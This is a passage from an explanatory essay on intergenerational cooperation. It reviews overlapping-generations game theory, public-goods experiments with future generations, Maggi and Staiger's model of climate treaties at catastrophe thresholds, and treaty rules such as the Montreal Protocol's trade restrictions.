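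Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that cooperation cannot last in certain classes of games if new entrants see only recent history. It can last in other games, such as the five-member group, where newcomers need to see only the previous period. After a violation, everybody stops contributing at once, and a member who started again alone would lose money without reviving cooperation, so nobody gains by ignoring the violation.

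*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) proves that when players live long enough and can choose which of their past records to disclose, they almost always defect in every equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma. Long lives help cooperation in Kandori's theorem but harm it here, plausibly because a player with a long past has enough good records to show while hiding the bad ones.

*Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) analyses a model in which cheats cannot hide their records. Each player plays a prisoner's dilemma twice, with an old stranger when young and with a young stranger when old. Honest players cooperate unless their partner has a record of cheating a cooperator. Selfish players always cheat when old, because they have no later game to play. When young, they may cooperate to keep a clean record so that they can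 cheat someone when they are old.

When both players cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1. If a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1.5, selfish young players never cooperate when less than a third of the population is honest and always cooperate when more than half is. If the cheater gets 3, these thresholds rise to half and two thirds. Between the two thresholds, either outcome is possible.

Li and Lukyanov conclude that more honesty can reduce cooperation, because players may switch to the worse outcome as the honest share rises. But nothing in their model makes a rise in honesty cause that switch. In a third equilibrium, where only some selfish young players cooperate, cooperation does fall as honesty rises, but that equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more of them cooperate than it requires, the rest gain by cooperating too.

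They also find that clearing some cheats' records at random never increases cooperation, because it makes cheating safer, although their equations imply that it does increase cooperation in the unstable equilibrium. The model does not include mistaken accusations, which are one of the best reasons for clearing a record.

### Overlapping generations in the laboratory

In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) had students at Tilburg University play the pension game for the payoffs shown above, in Dutch guilders. After each choice there was a 90% chance that another player would join the line. Players could see all the earlier choices, so a rule of conditional support could have sustained cooperation, but only 5 of 31 choices were supportive. The students also wrote down complete strategies, and 28 of 39 planned to refuse support regardless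 of earlier choices.

Another set of students first read advice, based on an earlier participant's suggestion, to support their predecessor if everyone before them had done so and otherwise to refuse. Support rose to 11 of 30 choices. Of the 38 students who received the advice, 20 wrote strategies that depended on earlier choices, but 16 still planned always to refuse. The economists write in the abstract of the published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), that most advised students ignored earlier choices, but by the working paper's count slightly fewer than half did.

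Refusing paid better even after the advice, averaging 42.50 guilders against 36 for supporting. Players supported 60% of predecessors who had been supportive, but also 29% of those who had refused. Given that rate of support for refusers, supporting would have paid only if at least 76% of supporters had been supported in return.

Offerman and colleagues then combined the written strategies in a million simulated lines. With the advice, support started at 37% and soon fell to 7%, below the 18% without advice. One stubborn refuser could make everyone who followed the strict rule refuse from then on. Replacing that rule with one that spares people who punish a refuser raised support only to 23%.

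Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, tested overlap more directly by comparing two ways of replacing the members of two-person organisations: one at a time or both at once. When members overlapped, newcomers responded to what had happened before they arrived, as the theory requires, but cooperation hardly increased.

Overlap had a larger effect in an experiment reported in *Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015). Groups of four played a game much like the five-member example, in which each dollar contributed returned 40 cents to every member. Some groups played 12 periods together. In others, a newcomer replaced one member every three periods, and the game lasted 36 periods, though nobody played more than 12. In both versions, players began by contributing a little under half of their money. Contributions then fell by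 about 3 percentage points a period in the fixed groups and by less than 1 point in the overlapping ones.

Members of the overlapping groups gave more than their group's average in their first two periods and less in their last three, much as Cremer's theory suggests. But fear of punishment by later generations probably wasn't the reason, because Duffy and Lafky told newcomers nothing about earlier contributions, and the standard theory predicts that nobody will contribute in either kind of group. Newcomers expected the group to contribute about half of its money, however late they joined, and gave generously themselves. Older members also reduced their giving less with experience than players in the fixed groups did.

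## Agreements that future generations cannot join

The newcomers in these experiments shared a group with some of their predecessors, but people living with today's carbon dioxide a century from now will have no contact with those who emitted it. They can't sign a treaty now, offer anything in return for emission cuts, or punish a government that lets them down. In *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, Maggi and Staiger (2022) ask how much a climate treaty can achieve if their absence is its only handicap, so they assume that every country joins and complies. The title refers to the activist Greta Thunberg, who told world leaders in 2019 that young people would never forgive them for failing to act.

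### Who bears the harm

In the model, each generation lives for one period and leaves the next one its carbon. Emitting c units gives a country a benefit B(c) from consumption. With M countries, the world's stock of carbon changes according to

Cₜ = (1 − ρ)Cₜ₋₁ + total emissions,

where ρ is the share that nature removes in each generation. A country's well-being is B(c) − λC, so each unit of carbon does damage of λ to every country. If the stock passes a threshold, catastrophe follows.

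Suppose there are ten countries with B(c) = 100 − (10 − c)²/2, λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2. An extra unit of emissions causes damage of 0.2 to the country that emits it and 1.8 to the other nine combined. The next generation inherits 80% of the unit, and the one after inherits 64%. If a planner gives each generation 75% of the weight of the one before, or about 1% less each year if a generation lasts 30 years, the weighted damage to later generations adds up to 0.3 at home and 2.7 abroad.

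Maggi and Staiger call harm to people now living in other countries "horizontal", harm to later generations at home "vertical" and harm to later generations abroad "diagonal". In this example, diagonal harm is more than half of the total. Future generations cannot bargain, so a treaty can deal only with the horizontal harm.

Countries emit until the benefit of one more unit, 10 − c, equals the damage they count. Writing w for the planner's weight of 0.75, this gives:

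| | Damage counted per unit | Emissions per country | Level where carbon would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | λ = 0.2 | 9.8 | 490 |
| Treaty among the living | Mλ = 2 | 8 | 400 |
| Planner | Mλ/(1 − w(1 − ρ)) = 5 | 5 | 250 |

If future generations could join the talks and pay the living to emit less, the parties would count the damage to every generation. In this example, that damage is 10 per unit of emissions, which is enough to stop emissions altogether.

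### The rescue at the brink

Now suppose that the threshold for catastrophe is a stock of 300 units for every country. Without a treaty, the first four generations emit 9.8 units per country, and the stock rises to 98, 176, 239 and 289. The same emissions from the fifth generation would raise the stock to 329, so that generation cuts its emissions to 6.9 per country, which brings the stock to exactly 300. Every later generation can emit only 6 per country, the amount that nature removes.

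No one has to enforce these cuts. If nine countries emit 6 each and the tenth emits more, it causes a catastrophe that it also suffers, as in Barrett's threshold model. Maggi and Staiger treat the loss as infinite, but in this example any loss above 7.2 is enough to deter a country, because it would gain 7.2 by returning to emissions of 9.8. Earlier generations had no such reason to cut emissions, because their own emissions did not take the world past the threshold.

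The rescue leaves people worse off than their parents, because they live with nearly the highest safe level of carbon and must also consume less. The table shows each generation's well-being.

| Generation | No treaty | Treaty | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80.4 | 82.0 | 77.5 |
| 2nd | 64.7 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| 4th | 42.1 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| 6th | 32.0 | 39.0 | 50.6 |
| 8th | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.9 |
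| Distant future | 32.0 | 32.0 | 37.5 |

The planner's policy prevents countries from reaching the brink, while the treaty only delays it by two generations. Only the first generation would be better off under the treaty than under the planner's policy, but that generation does the negotiating. Each later generation faces the same temptation because, whatever stock it inherits, it gains 4.5 if every country emits 8 units instead of 5.

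The effect of leaving out later generations depends on the threshold. If it is between 400 and 490, the treaty never brings the world to the brink, but it allows more carbon than the planner would. Between 250 and 400, the treaty leads to the brink, which the planner would avoid. Maggi and Staiger think this middle case best fits Thunberg's complaint. Below 250, even the planner lets the world reach the brink, but later and more gradually. With a threshold of 200, the planner's emissions start just under 5 per country and decline gradually to 4, while the treaty's stay at 8 and then fall abruptly to about 4.

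In this model, a treaty among the living always helps later generations, even though nobody negotiates for them. Maggi and Staiger contrast this with a 1997 model by Andrew John and Rowena Pecchenino, in which cooperation can harm later generations because it makes the economy more efficient and so raises consumption.

Once the world reaches the brink, a treaty can do little except help countries settle on the right equilibrium. Maggi and Staiger suggest that this might explain why the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets gave way to the Paris Agreement's voluntary pledges. This explanation seems weak, because Harstad's model of pledges accounts for the change without a threshold, and governments at the brink should be pledging enough to avoid crossing it.

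### When some countries face disaster first

Small island states such as the Maldives may face disaster long before other countries do. Suppose the threshold is 300 for one such country and much higher for the other nine. If the island country collapses, its people suffer a one-time loss L and move to the other countries, which lose r in total, or r/9 each, from their arrival.

The threatened country can't save itself, because the other nine emit 88 units between them and the stock stays at 300 only if the whole world emits no more than 60. Even if the threatened country emitted nothing, each of the others would have to cut to 6.7. Each would gain 4.9 by returning to 9.8, so they will help only if each would lose at least that much from the refugees. If they don't help, the threatened country has no reason to cut either, and it emits 9.8 until it collapses.

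Maggi and Staiger assume that no country at its collapse threshold can offset the pollution of the rest. If refugees place no burden on their hosts, countries collapse one after another until only the most resilient is left. That country avoids collapse because everyone in the world now lives there and has nowhere else to go.

Refugee costs can end this sequence earlier, and each collapse makes the next rescue more likely. The first country's refugees spread across nine others, but when only two countries remain, each holds half the world's population, and if one collapsed, the other would take in all its people. The survivors also have larger populations, so each bears more of the damage from its own emissions and pollutes less to begin with.

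Countries in nearly equal danger may help one another more readily than the model suggests. Maggi and Staiger say the distance between thresholds makes no difference, but that ignores how much carbon a country can add in one generation. If the other nine countries' thresholds were only 1 unit higher, a country that abandoned the rescue could add just 1 unit before destroying itself. It would gain 2.6 instead of 4.9, so a smaller refugee cost would be enough to deter it.

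A treaty can save countries that would otherwise collapse, because its members count L as well as r and can pay one another. To stop at 300, each of the ten countries must emit 6 units instead of the treaty's usual 8, which costs each of them 2, or 20 in total. The members therefore save the threatened country if L + r is at least 20 and let it collapse otherwise. With L = 50 and r = 20, for example, the country survives under a treaty but not without one, since the refugees would cost each host only 2.2.

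The threatened country may have to pay for its own rescue. If refugees cost nothing, each of the other nine is 0.4 better off letting it collapse than joining in equal cuts, so it must pay them at least 3.4 in total. A poor country may not have the money, in which case the treaty won't save it even though the rescue is worth more than it costs. The other countries could instead pay the vulnerable ones if, say, the vulnerable ones were poorer and valued their emissions more, but in the basic model countries differ only in their thresholds.

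Counting future people does not always save more countries. In an extreme case, nature removes no carbon and ordinary warming does no harm, so saving the threatened country requires that nobody ever emit again. With the benefit function above, each country then loses 50 in every generation. Treaty members count only their own generation's loss, 500 in total, and save the country if L + r exceeds 500. The planner also counts later generations' losses, for a total of 2,000. If L + r is 1,000, treaty members save the country, but the planner sacrifices it so that one generation bears the loss from the collapse and all later ones can emit freely.

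This depends on the costs of collapse being brief. In a longer version of the paper from November 2022, Maggi and Staiger add that if those costs continued in every later generation, giving the future more weight could never make a collapse more likely. They also suggest that trade could protect vulnerable countries, because their collapse would cost their trading partners more. Building sea walls may protect one country but make another the next to collapse.

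### Free-riding on a later rescue

The analysis so far has assumed that no generation cares about its children. If parents do care, they emit less, but they may also count on other countries to share the cost of a later rescue. This reliance on others differs from the free-riding in Battaglini and colleagues' investment games because it happens only when people expect a catastrophe to force everyone to act.

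One example has two countries and two generations, with the same benefit function, λ = 2 and no natural removal of carbon. Parents value their children's well-being 80% as much as their own. Without a threshold, each country emits 6.4 units in the first generation and 8 in the second, for a total of 28.8.

Now suppose catastrophe strikes if total emissions pass 28. The first generation emits more than it would without the threshold, about 6.9 per country, and leaves the second only 7.1. Without the threshold, an extra unit would do 2 of damage to the country's own children, which their parents count as 1.6. With the threshold, the children will stop at 28 whatever their parents do. An extra unit now forces the next generation to cut one unit, but the other country's children will make half of that cut. The parents count the loss to their own children as only 1.1, so they pollute more.

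A threshold below 24.8 outweighs this effect, because the approaching limit makes the first generation emit less than 6.4. Caring about children also never makes things worse overall, since selfish parents would have emitted 8.

Maggi and Staiger simulated the game with four generations. In some cases, the first generation polluted more because it expected the next two to make cuts. In others, early generations cut their emissions to keep carbon below the level at which their successors would start free-riding. In those cases the world never reached the brink, but the threat of it still changed what people did. When countries have different thresholds, a safer country can free-ride by polluting more while a vulnerable one cuts back to save itself. A treaty can prevent this kind of free-riding as well as the ordinary kind.

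These simulations leave out retaliation. Families that care about their descendants could in principle sustain cooperation by punishing past offences, but Maggi and Staiger rule this out by giving the game a known last generation.

### What the rescue depends on

The hopeful result is that selfish countries stop at the brink without a treaty. Maggi and Staiger argue that this still holds under uncertainty, but they consider a special kind, in which the threshold is either at a known level or does not exist. Any chance of an infinite loss then makes every country stop at that level.

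The result is much more fragile when the loss is finite and the threshold could be anywhere in a range, as in Barrett's model. If the threshold in the ten-country example is equally likely to be anywhere from 290 to 310, the countries will stay safely at 290 only if the loss is at least 80, compared with 7.2 when they knew the threshold was 300.

Disagreement about the danger could be worse than shared uncertainty. If six of the ten countries don't believe in the threshold and emit 9.8 each, the other four can still hold the stock at 300 by cutting to 0.3 each. If seven don't believe in it, the remaining three can't prevent the catastrophe even if they emit nothing. A treaty would then be useful at the brink, but governments that deny the danger seem to have little reason to sign one strict enough.

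The rescue also requires the generation that crosses the threshold to suffer the consequences. If crossing it starts the slow collapse of an ice sheet that ruins people several generations later, a selfish generation will not stop. A generation that cares about its children may stop, but if each generation gives the next half the weight it gives itself, a loss three generations away counts for only an eighth. The model also assumes that countries can cut their emissions as fast as they like, but power stations, steelworks and buildings last for decades, so a generation that waits until the threshold is close may be too late to avoid crossing it.

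Finally, the countries have to agree on who cuts. Everybody carrying on polluting is also an equilibrium, as in Barrett's model. There are many equilibria in which the world survives but some countries cut more than others, such as five emitting 7 units and five emitting 5. Maggi and Staiger assume that identical countries will settle on equal cuts, but real countries are not identical, and each would want the equilibrium in which it emits 7. Holding out can win a country better terms in this kind of dispute. The model leaves no time for such a dispute, and half of Milinski's high-risk groups failed even with ten rounds to sort it out.

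Economists may still test these assumptions more fully. Staiger's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) listed the study as a working paper, and *Robert W. Staiger*, his page in the economics research database RePEc, shows no journal version. RePEc lists two papers that cite Maggi and Staiger, both about the erosion of trust.

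## Experiments on cooperation with future generations

Maggi and Staiger model what happens if each generation is selfish. Real people may care about strangers who come after them, and experimenters have measured how much money people will give up for these strangers. In the overlapping-generations experiments, players shared a group with some of their successors. But in most of the experiments below, the later players never meet the earlier ones and cannot reward or punish them.

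### A pool that refills

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game to isolate the problem of cooperating with future generations. Each generation is a group of five people who share a pool of 100 units, and each person can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next group. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. People who take less therefore earn less themselves, and only later groups benefit. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another. If every generation takes half the pool, they earn 250 units between them on average, compared with 100 if the first takes everything.

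The researchers recruited about 3,000 Americans online for seven versions of the game and started 20 pools in each. When people could take what they liked, 68% took no more than a fair share of 10 units, but the pools still ran out quickly. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool. That number fell to 2 in the third generation and none in the fourth.

One greedy player can cause this. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60. When 68% of people take no more than a fair share, the chance that all five members of a random group do so is only about 15%.

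In another version, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

### Why the vote works

Under median voting, three people who propose 10 units overrule two who propose 20. If 68% of people still proposed a fair share, they would form a majority in 81% of groups, whereas all five members would propose a fair share in only 15%. Even with median voting, a pool would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting through five generations.

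The vote also changed what people chose, raising the share who chose 10 units or less to 88%. Many people are conditional cooperators, who will hold back only if they expect others to do the same. Without a vote, such a person has to trust all four of the others, but with one they need only two others to vote for restraint, and nobody in their generation can end up with more than they do. When 88% of people choose 10 units or less, moderate voters have a majority in about 99% of groups, and a pool has a 93% chance of lasting through five generations.

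All this depends on most voters caring about their successors. In an ordinary public goods game, even selfish people would vote for full cooperation, because the vote binds everyone and they all share the benefit. In this game they would vote to take everything, so a mostly selfish group would empty the pool with or without a vote.

Hauser and colleagues also made restraint less attractive by lowering the chance of another generation or by requiring groups to leave 60% or 70% of the pool. Voting still kept between 71% and 94% of generations supplied, compared with 6% in the original game without a vote.

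Voting did much worse when it bound only some of the players. In this version, three people followed the median of their own three votes, while the other two took whatever they liked. The pool survived the first generation in 70% of games, but over all generations the figure was only 32%. If the three voters take 10 each, the other two can take only 20 between them before the pool runs out. Hauser and colleagues compare this to the Kyoto Protocol, whose emission limits bound only some countries.

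They also found that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. This is weak support for the experiment's findings, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways. The index they used also gives credit for secure and affordable energy, which benefits present voters.

### Punishing contemporaries

*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) tested whether members of a generation could discipline one another, since no world government can force countries to obey a majority. The experiment divided 420 students at two German universities into 35 lines of four groups of three. Each member of the first group received €10. If the three gave up at least €15 between them, members of the next group also received €10 each and faced the same choice.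 The fourth group made no decision, and its members received €5 each if the third group had met the target.

In 18 of the lines, students saw what the others in their group had given and could then pay €1 to take €3 away from one of them, up to twice per group member. They could not punish earlier or later groups.

| Share of games in which the money or pool reached each generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
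|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues, no rules | 22% | 11% | 0% |
| Lohse and Waichman, no punishment | 29% | 12% | 0% |
| Lohse and Waichman, punishment | 56% | 28% | 17% |
| Hauser and colleagues, binding vote | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two versions without rules gave almost the same result, although one used American adults online and the other used German students in a laboratory, with smaller groups and more money. In both, 68% of people gave up at least half. Lohse and Waichman also cite a direct replication of the original game that found the same collapse.

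Punishment raised the share of people who did their part only from 68% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. But all three members of a group usually had to do their part, so a small change in individual behavior makes a large difference to groups. If people decide independently, the chance that all three cooperate rises from 31% to 49%.

Since each student contributed only once, punishment could work only as a deterrent. Purely selfish students would never pay to punish, and a low contribution cost the giver's contemporaries nothing. Even so, 42% of the students in first groups that missed the target punished someone, and over 90% of punishers gave a reason showing concern for fairness to later groups.

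The students did not earn significantly more on average when they could punish, because the fees and fines used up much of the gain. The evidence that punishment kept more lines going is only moderately strong. The effect is statistically significant when every later generation counts as a separate observation, but generations in the same line depend on one another.

### One decider or three

These groups may have failed because people cared too little about the future or because they did not trust one another. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations at a science festival in Montpellier (*Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, 2026). In one version of the game, one person decided for a whole generation. In the other, three people decided at the same time without communicating. In both versions, a fair share meant giving up €4.50 per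 person.

In the first generation, 97.8% of the 137 lone deciders took a fair share or less, compared with 69.9% of the 123 people in groups of three. From these rates and those for later generations, Bayle and colleagues calculated that the resource would last 4.7 generations out of five with lone deciders and 1.7 with groups. Counting how much each person took gives somewhat longer estimates, because some people took well below their share and offset those who took more than theirs.

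Bayle and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is conflict among contemporaries, which fits the success of voting. But they did not ask participants how much they expected others to take. Some may have thought restraint would be wasted, while others may have told themselves that somebody else would save the resource, an excuse that a person deciding alone does not have. Visitors to a science festival probably care more about the environment than most people, so 97.8% is likely too high for the general public.

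An earlier working paper, *Taking the well-being of future generations seriously* (Grolleau, Sutan and Vranceanu, 2013), similarly found that people cooperated more when their contributions went to a future group than when their own group shared them. Perhaps people mind free-riders less when the free-riders do not profit from other people's contributions.

### Rewards that go to someone else

*Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) reported a bleaker result from a version of Milinski's collective-risk game. The target was again €120, but each player risked a separate €45 rather than the money they had kept. If their group reached the target, players would receive the €45 the next day in one version and seven weeks later in another. In a third, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate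 over several decades but not the players in particular.

Among groups promised cash the next day, 70% reached the target. According to Jacquet's own account, *DELAYED GRATIFICATION HURTS CLIMATE CHANGE COOPERATION* (2013), none of the 11 groups promised trees did, though one collected €116. A delay of seven weeks lowered the success rate by less.

The tree-planting version changed when the benefit would come, who would receive it and what form it would take. A player who gave a fair share of €20 when the reward was cash could expect to get back more than that, while one who gave it for trees got no money back. Selfish players would have given nothing for trees, so €116 is a remarkable amount. Generosity still fell short of the target, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to the long delay. The players might have been just as reluctant to pay for fully grown trees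 for a stranger.

In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) had 430 students in Singapore play in 86 groups of five. A group that took more than half of its 100-point pool would leave the next group only 70 points. To give people a personal reason to protect the pool, they told half of the groups that they had a 50% chance of inheriting their own pool in the next part of the game.

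In a game with a single decision, 46% of the students with this stake took a fair share or less, compared with 36% of those without it. The stake was too small to make restraint profitable. A player who took 10 points instead of 20 gave up 10. Even if that saved the pool, the player had only an even chance of receiving a fifth of the 30 points saved, which is worth 3 points on average. The promise of a personal return may have made people think about the future without giving them enough selfish reason to take less.

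The effect also depended on background sound. Some groups played in silence, some to nature sounds and some to the noise of people chatting in a café. With the café noise, students who had a stake in the future took more than those without one, though each combination of sound and stake had only 14 or 15 groups. Chang and colleagues suggest that the noise made people feel part of a crowd and doubt that the pool would last, but this is only a hypothesis.

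Even so, all but one of the groups took too much for their pools to survive. When the students played over five rounds and could see the total rise, only 8% kept to a fair share.

### Short-lived deciders and lasting damage

Environmental damage often accumulates over time. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*, modeled this with a game for groups of three. In each round, every player chose from 1 to 11 tokens, representing emissions. Seven tokens gave the highest immediate payoff, but each token reduced everyone's payoffs in later rounds. If all three players always chose 4 tokens, each would earn 703 points in every round. If they always chose 7, each would earn 937 in the first round, then 453, 308, 265 and 252.

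Sherstyuk and colleagues compared three versions of a game with 162 people in total. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. The best total for the group was 12 tokens, and the selfish total for players with no stake in later rounds was 21.

| Who decides | What each player earns | Average tokens per group |
|---|---|---|
| The same three people in every round | Their payoffs from all rounds | 13.6 |
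| Three new people in every round | Their own payoff and those of all their successors | 15.3 |
| Three new people in every round | Their own payoff only | 18.0 |

People who earned nothing from later rounds still used fewer tokens than selfishness would predict. Paying participants for their successors' results lowered token use further, but not to the level of long-lived players. Over time, use approached about 12 tokens in the long-lived groups and about 16 in the short-lived groups with the same financial incentives.

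Distrust is a likely reason. A long-lived player who cuts emissions can keep cutting them, while a short-lived player has to hope that strangers will continue the cuts. The short-lived players with a stake in the future also tended to choose more tokens than they expected from others in their group, and more than they advised their successors to.

Players could pass advice to their successors, but it did not always help. In one chain of selfishly paid groups, a player wrote that those who followed should "never go beyond 5 to save your future generations", but a player in the next round advised, "Get the most out of it NOW!"

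Each version had only four to six chains, so the exact averages are uncertain. But the players had a good deal of practice and earned about $29 each, so carelessness is a less likely explanation than in a ten-minute online game.

### People who speak for the future

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tried appointing people to represent future generations. In a laboratory game, groups of three students chose between keeping more for themselves and leaving more for the next group. Groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later generations, as an "imaginary future person", made more sustainable choices than groups without one.

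The deputy did not help when Saijo and other colleagues tried the method with members of the public in Bangladesh. They replaced the deputy with a procedure called "future ahead and back", which led to more sustainable choices. Everyone first imagines belonging to the next generation and states what they would want the present one to do. They then return to the present and make the real choice. A deputy has to persuade two other people, while in this procedure all three consider the decision from the next generation's point of view.

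Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tested the procedure on 97 individuals, each of whom stood for a whole generation. Each could take a payoff of X, which permanently cut later generations' possible earnings by D, or take X − D and do no harm. Each person made this choice in 36 situations that varied in the payoffs and in what earlier generations had chosen.

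People made the sustainable choice 33.7% of the time without the procedure and 44.5% of the time with it. This difference looks very unlikely to be due to chance if all 3,492 choices are treated as independent, but each person's 36 choices are not independent of one another. When Shahen and colleagues compared people instead of choices, a difference this large would have occurred by chance about 7% of the time.

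The raw figures may also understate the effect. By chance, 55% of the people who played without the procedure had scored as generous on a separate test, compared with 33% of those who used it. After adjusting for this and for the situations, Shahen and colleagues estimated an improvement of about 16 percentage points. The procedure helped most when D was large compared with X, so that only a few more selfish choices would exhaust the resource.

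### Legacies and loyalties

People may also protect the future because they want to leave something behind. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated Jacquet's experiment, in 2019 or earlier, with 180 people at an Australian university. As before, groups cooperated well for cash the next day and poorly for trees. Cooperation recovered in ten other groups that also played for trees but read three short messages during the game, about the certainty of death, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of people who fought in the Second World War.

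All ten groups read all three messages, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered. The messages also made it fairly obvious what the experimenters hoped to see.

Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, tested two legacy motives separately in an online experiment with 230 people. Participants did a writing task and then played the intergenerational goods game with two simulated partners. Those whose task encouraged a wish to have a lasting impact gave an average of 6.48 of their 10 tokens, compared with 5.67 in a control group. Those whose task encouraged a wish to be remembered well gave 6.01, which was not significantly more than the control group. Reputation may still matter, since everyone played anonymously and had no prospect of being remembered.

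The control group already gave more than 5 tokens, the amount that would have met the target if everyone had given it. The legacy task therefore made willing people more generous, but the experiment could not show whether the task would help a real group with a few greedy members meet the target.

Concern for successors also depends on which group they belong to. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025), Imada, Inoue and colleagues sorted 1,393 people into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each person could take 3,600 points and leave a successor with worse options, or take 2,700 and leave the options unchanged. The share who chose 2,700 was 58% when the successor would come from their own group, 49% when they knew nothing about the successor's group, and 41% when the successor would come from the other group.

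If such a trivial difference matters, nationality might matter more. The researchers found the same pattern when 1,781 Japanese people considered Japanese, Chinese or unidentified successors, but the participants only imagined playing, with no money at stake. An appeal to protect "our" descendants may therefore work better for a local fishery than for the climate, because most of the people who benefit from protecting the climate will live in other countries.

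### Small stakes

Even the choices with real money cost participants little. In the painting experiment, restraint cost 45 pence, and only one participant in ten received a payment based on their choice. Taking a fair share cost about 50 cents in Hauser's game and about €5 in Lohse and Waichman's. Roughly the same proportion of people were willing to take a fair share in both games, so a tenfold difference in cost seems to matter little when the amounts are this small.

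People might behave differently if much larger sums were at stake. Shahen and colleagues cite a review of dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to give to another who has no say. It found that people become less willing to give as the stakes rise. If the same is true of gifts to the future, groups that failed to save a shared pool for a few euros would probably do no better when restraint was more expensive. It is less certain that a vote, a deputy or a message about legacies would still help, because people would have to make a much larger sacrifice.

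## Treaty rules that make joining pay

Governments can write treaty rules that make joining profitable once enough others have joined, rather than relying on generosity. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, countries stay in because leaving would lead to a worse treaty. Tying access to trade to membership can give them a more direct reason to stay.

### Finding the tipping point

Suppose twenty countries share a polluted sea, and joining a clean-up treaty costs each of them 3 a year more than its own efforts bring it. Outsiders benefit from the cleaner water too, so every country prefers to stay out. Now suppose that members put a tariff on outsiders' goods, and that each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5 a year. Joining then brings a country 0.5 for each country already in. If there are m of them, its net gain is

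0.5m − 3.

The first country to join loses 3 and the fifth loses 1. The seventh breaks even and every later one gains, so the tipping point is six members. As in the stag hunt, there are two equilibria, one in which nobody joins and one in which all twenty countries do. Each new member makes staying out less attractive, whereas in Barrett's treaty model large agreements collapsed because members gained by leaving.

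The countries still need a way to get to six. Many treaties have a minimum participation rule, which means no country is bound until enough have signed. If this treaty takes effect at the sixth signature, each founder has five partners and loses 0.5 until a seventh country joins. Setting the minimum at seven removes that loss. Signing is then safe, because a country either owes nothing or has enough partners to cover its costs.

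If the treaty took effect with three signatures, the founders would lose 2 each. A fourth member would lose 1.5, so nobody would follow them. If the treaty needed all twenty countries, any one of them could block it or demand a lot in return for signing. With a minimum of seven, it would fail only if at least fourteen refused. Since nobody can measure these costs exactly, it seems wise to set the minimum a little above the estimated tipping point.

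### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty of this kind protects the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how members had to cut production and consumption in steps. They could not trade CFCs, or products that used them, with countries outside the treaty.

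The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. A few small countries therefore could not bring it into force alone, and once it was in force, most of the world market would soon close to countries that had not joined.

Rich members also helped poorer ones pay for the change. In the example above, a poor country whose costs were 12 instead of 3 would stay out even if the other nineteen had joined, because escaping their tariffs is worth only 9.5. A payment of slightly more than 2.5 would make joining worthwhile. Without the tariffs, the payment would have to be more than 12.

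India was in something like this position. It planned to expand its use of CFCs and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and members had promised money for the phase-out. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, the protocol began with 24 countries, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it.

Barrett (2016) argued in *The Paris Agreement* that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination. Climate negotiators had repeatedly relied on voluntary contributions, which leave the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. Ordinary enforcement requires someone to keep punishing offenders, which often harms the punisher too. Countries joined the Montreal Protocol to keep their markets, and once all of them had joined, there was nobody left to punish. CFCs also warm the planet,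 and Barrett cited an estimate that the protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

The trade rule may not be the only reason the ozone treaty succeeded. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several things that made the ozone problem easier to solve. People understood the risk of skin cancer, reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Some influential countries would have gained by acting alone, so they were never in a prisoner's dilemma.

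The largest American producer, DuPont, also stood to profit from the substitutes, because its CFC patents had expired. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the deal until it was signed. Companies looked seriously for alternatives only afterwards, and found more than they had expected. A 2015 statistical study by Wagner found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify, and attributed this to the trade rule. The protocol probably succeeded because the treaty was well designed and the problem was fairly easy to solve.

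Fossil fuels are a harder case, as Barrett acknowledges, because they power the whole economy and oil companies have no obvious advantage in making the replacements. The political scientist Jessica Green argues that lobbying by those companies is the main obstacle to climate policy, and that progress will stay slow until governments deal with it. A trade rule could counter this lobbying only indirectly, by giving exporters a reason to lobby for climate policy.

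### Reviewing pledges

The Paris Agreement has no trade rule. Instead, governments review one another's pledges. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested such reviews on 195 German students in groups of five.

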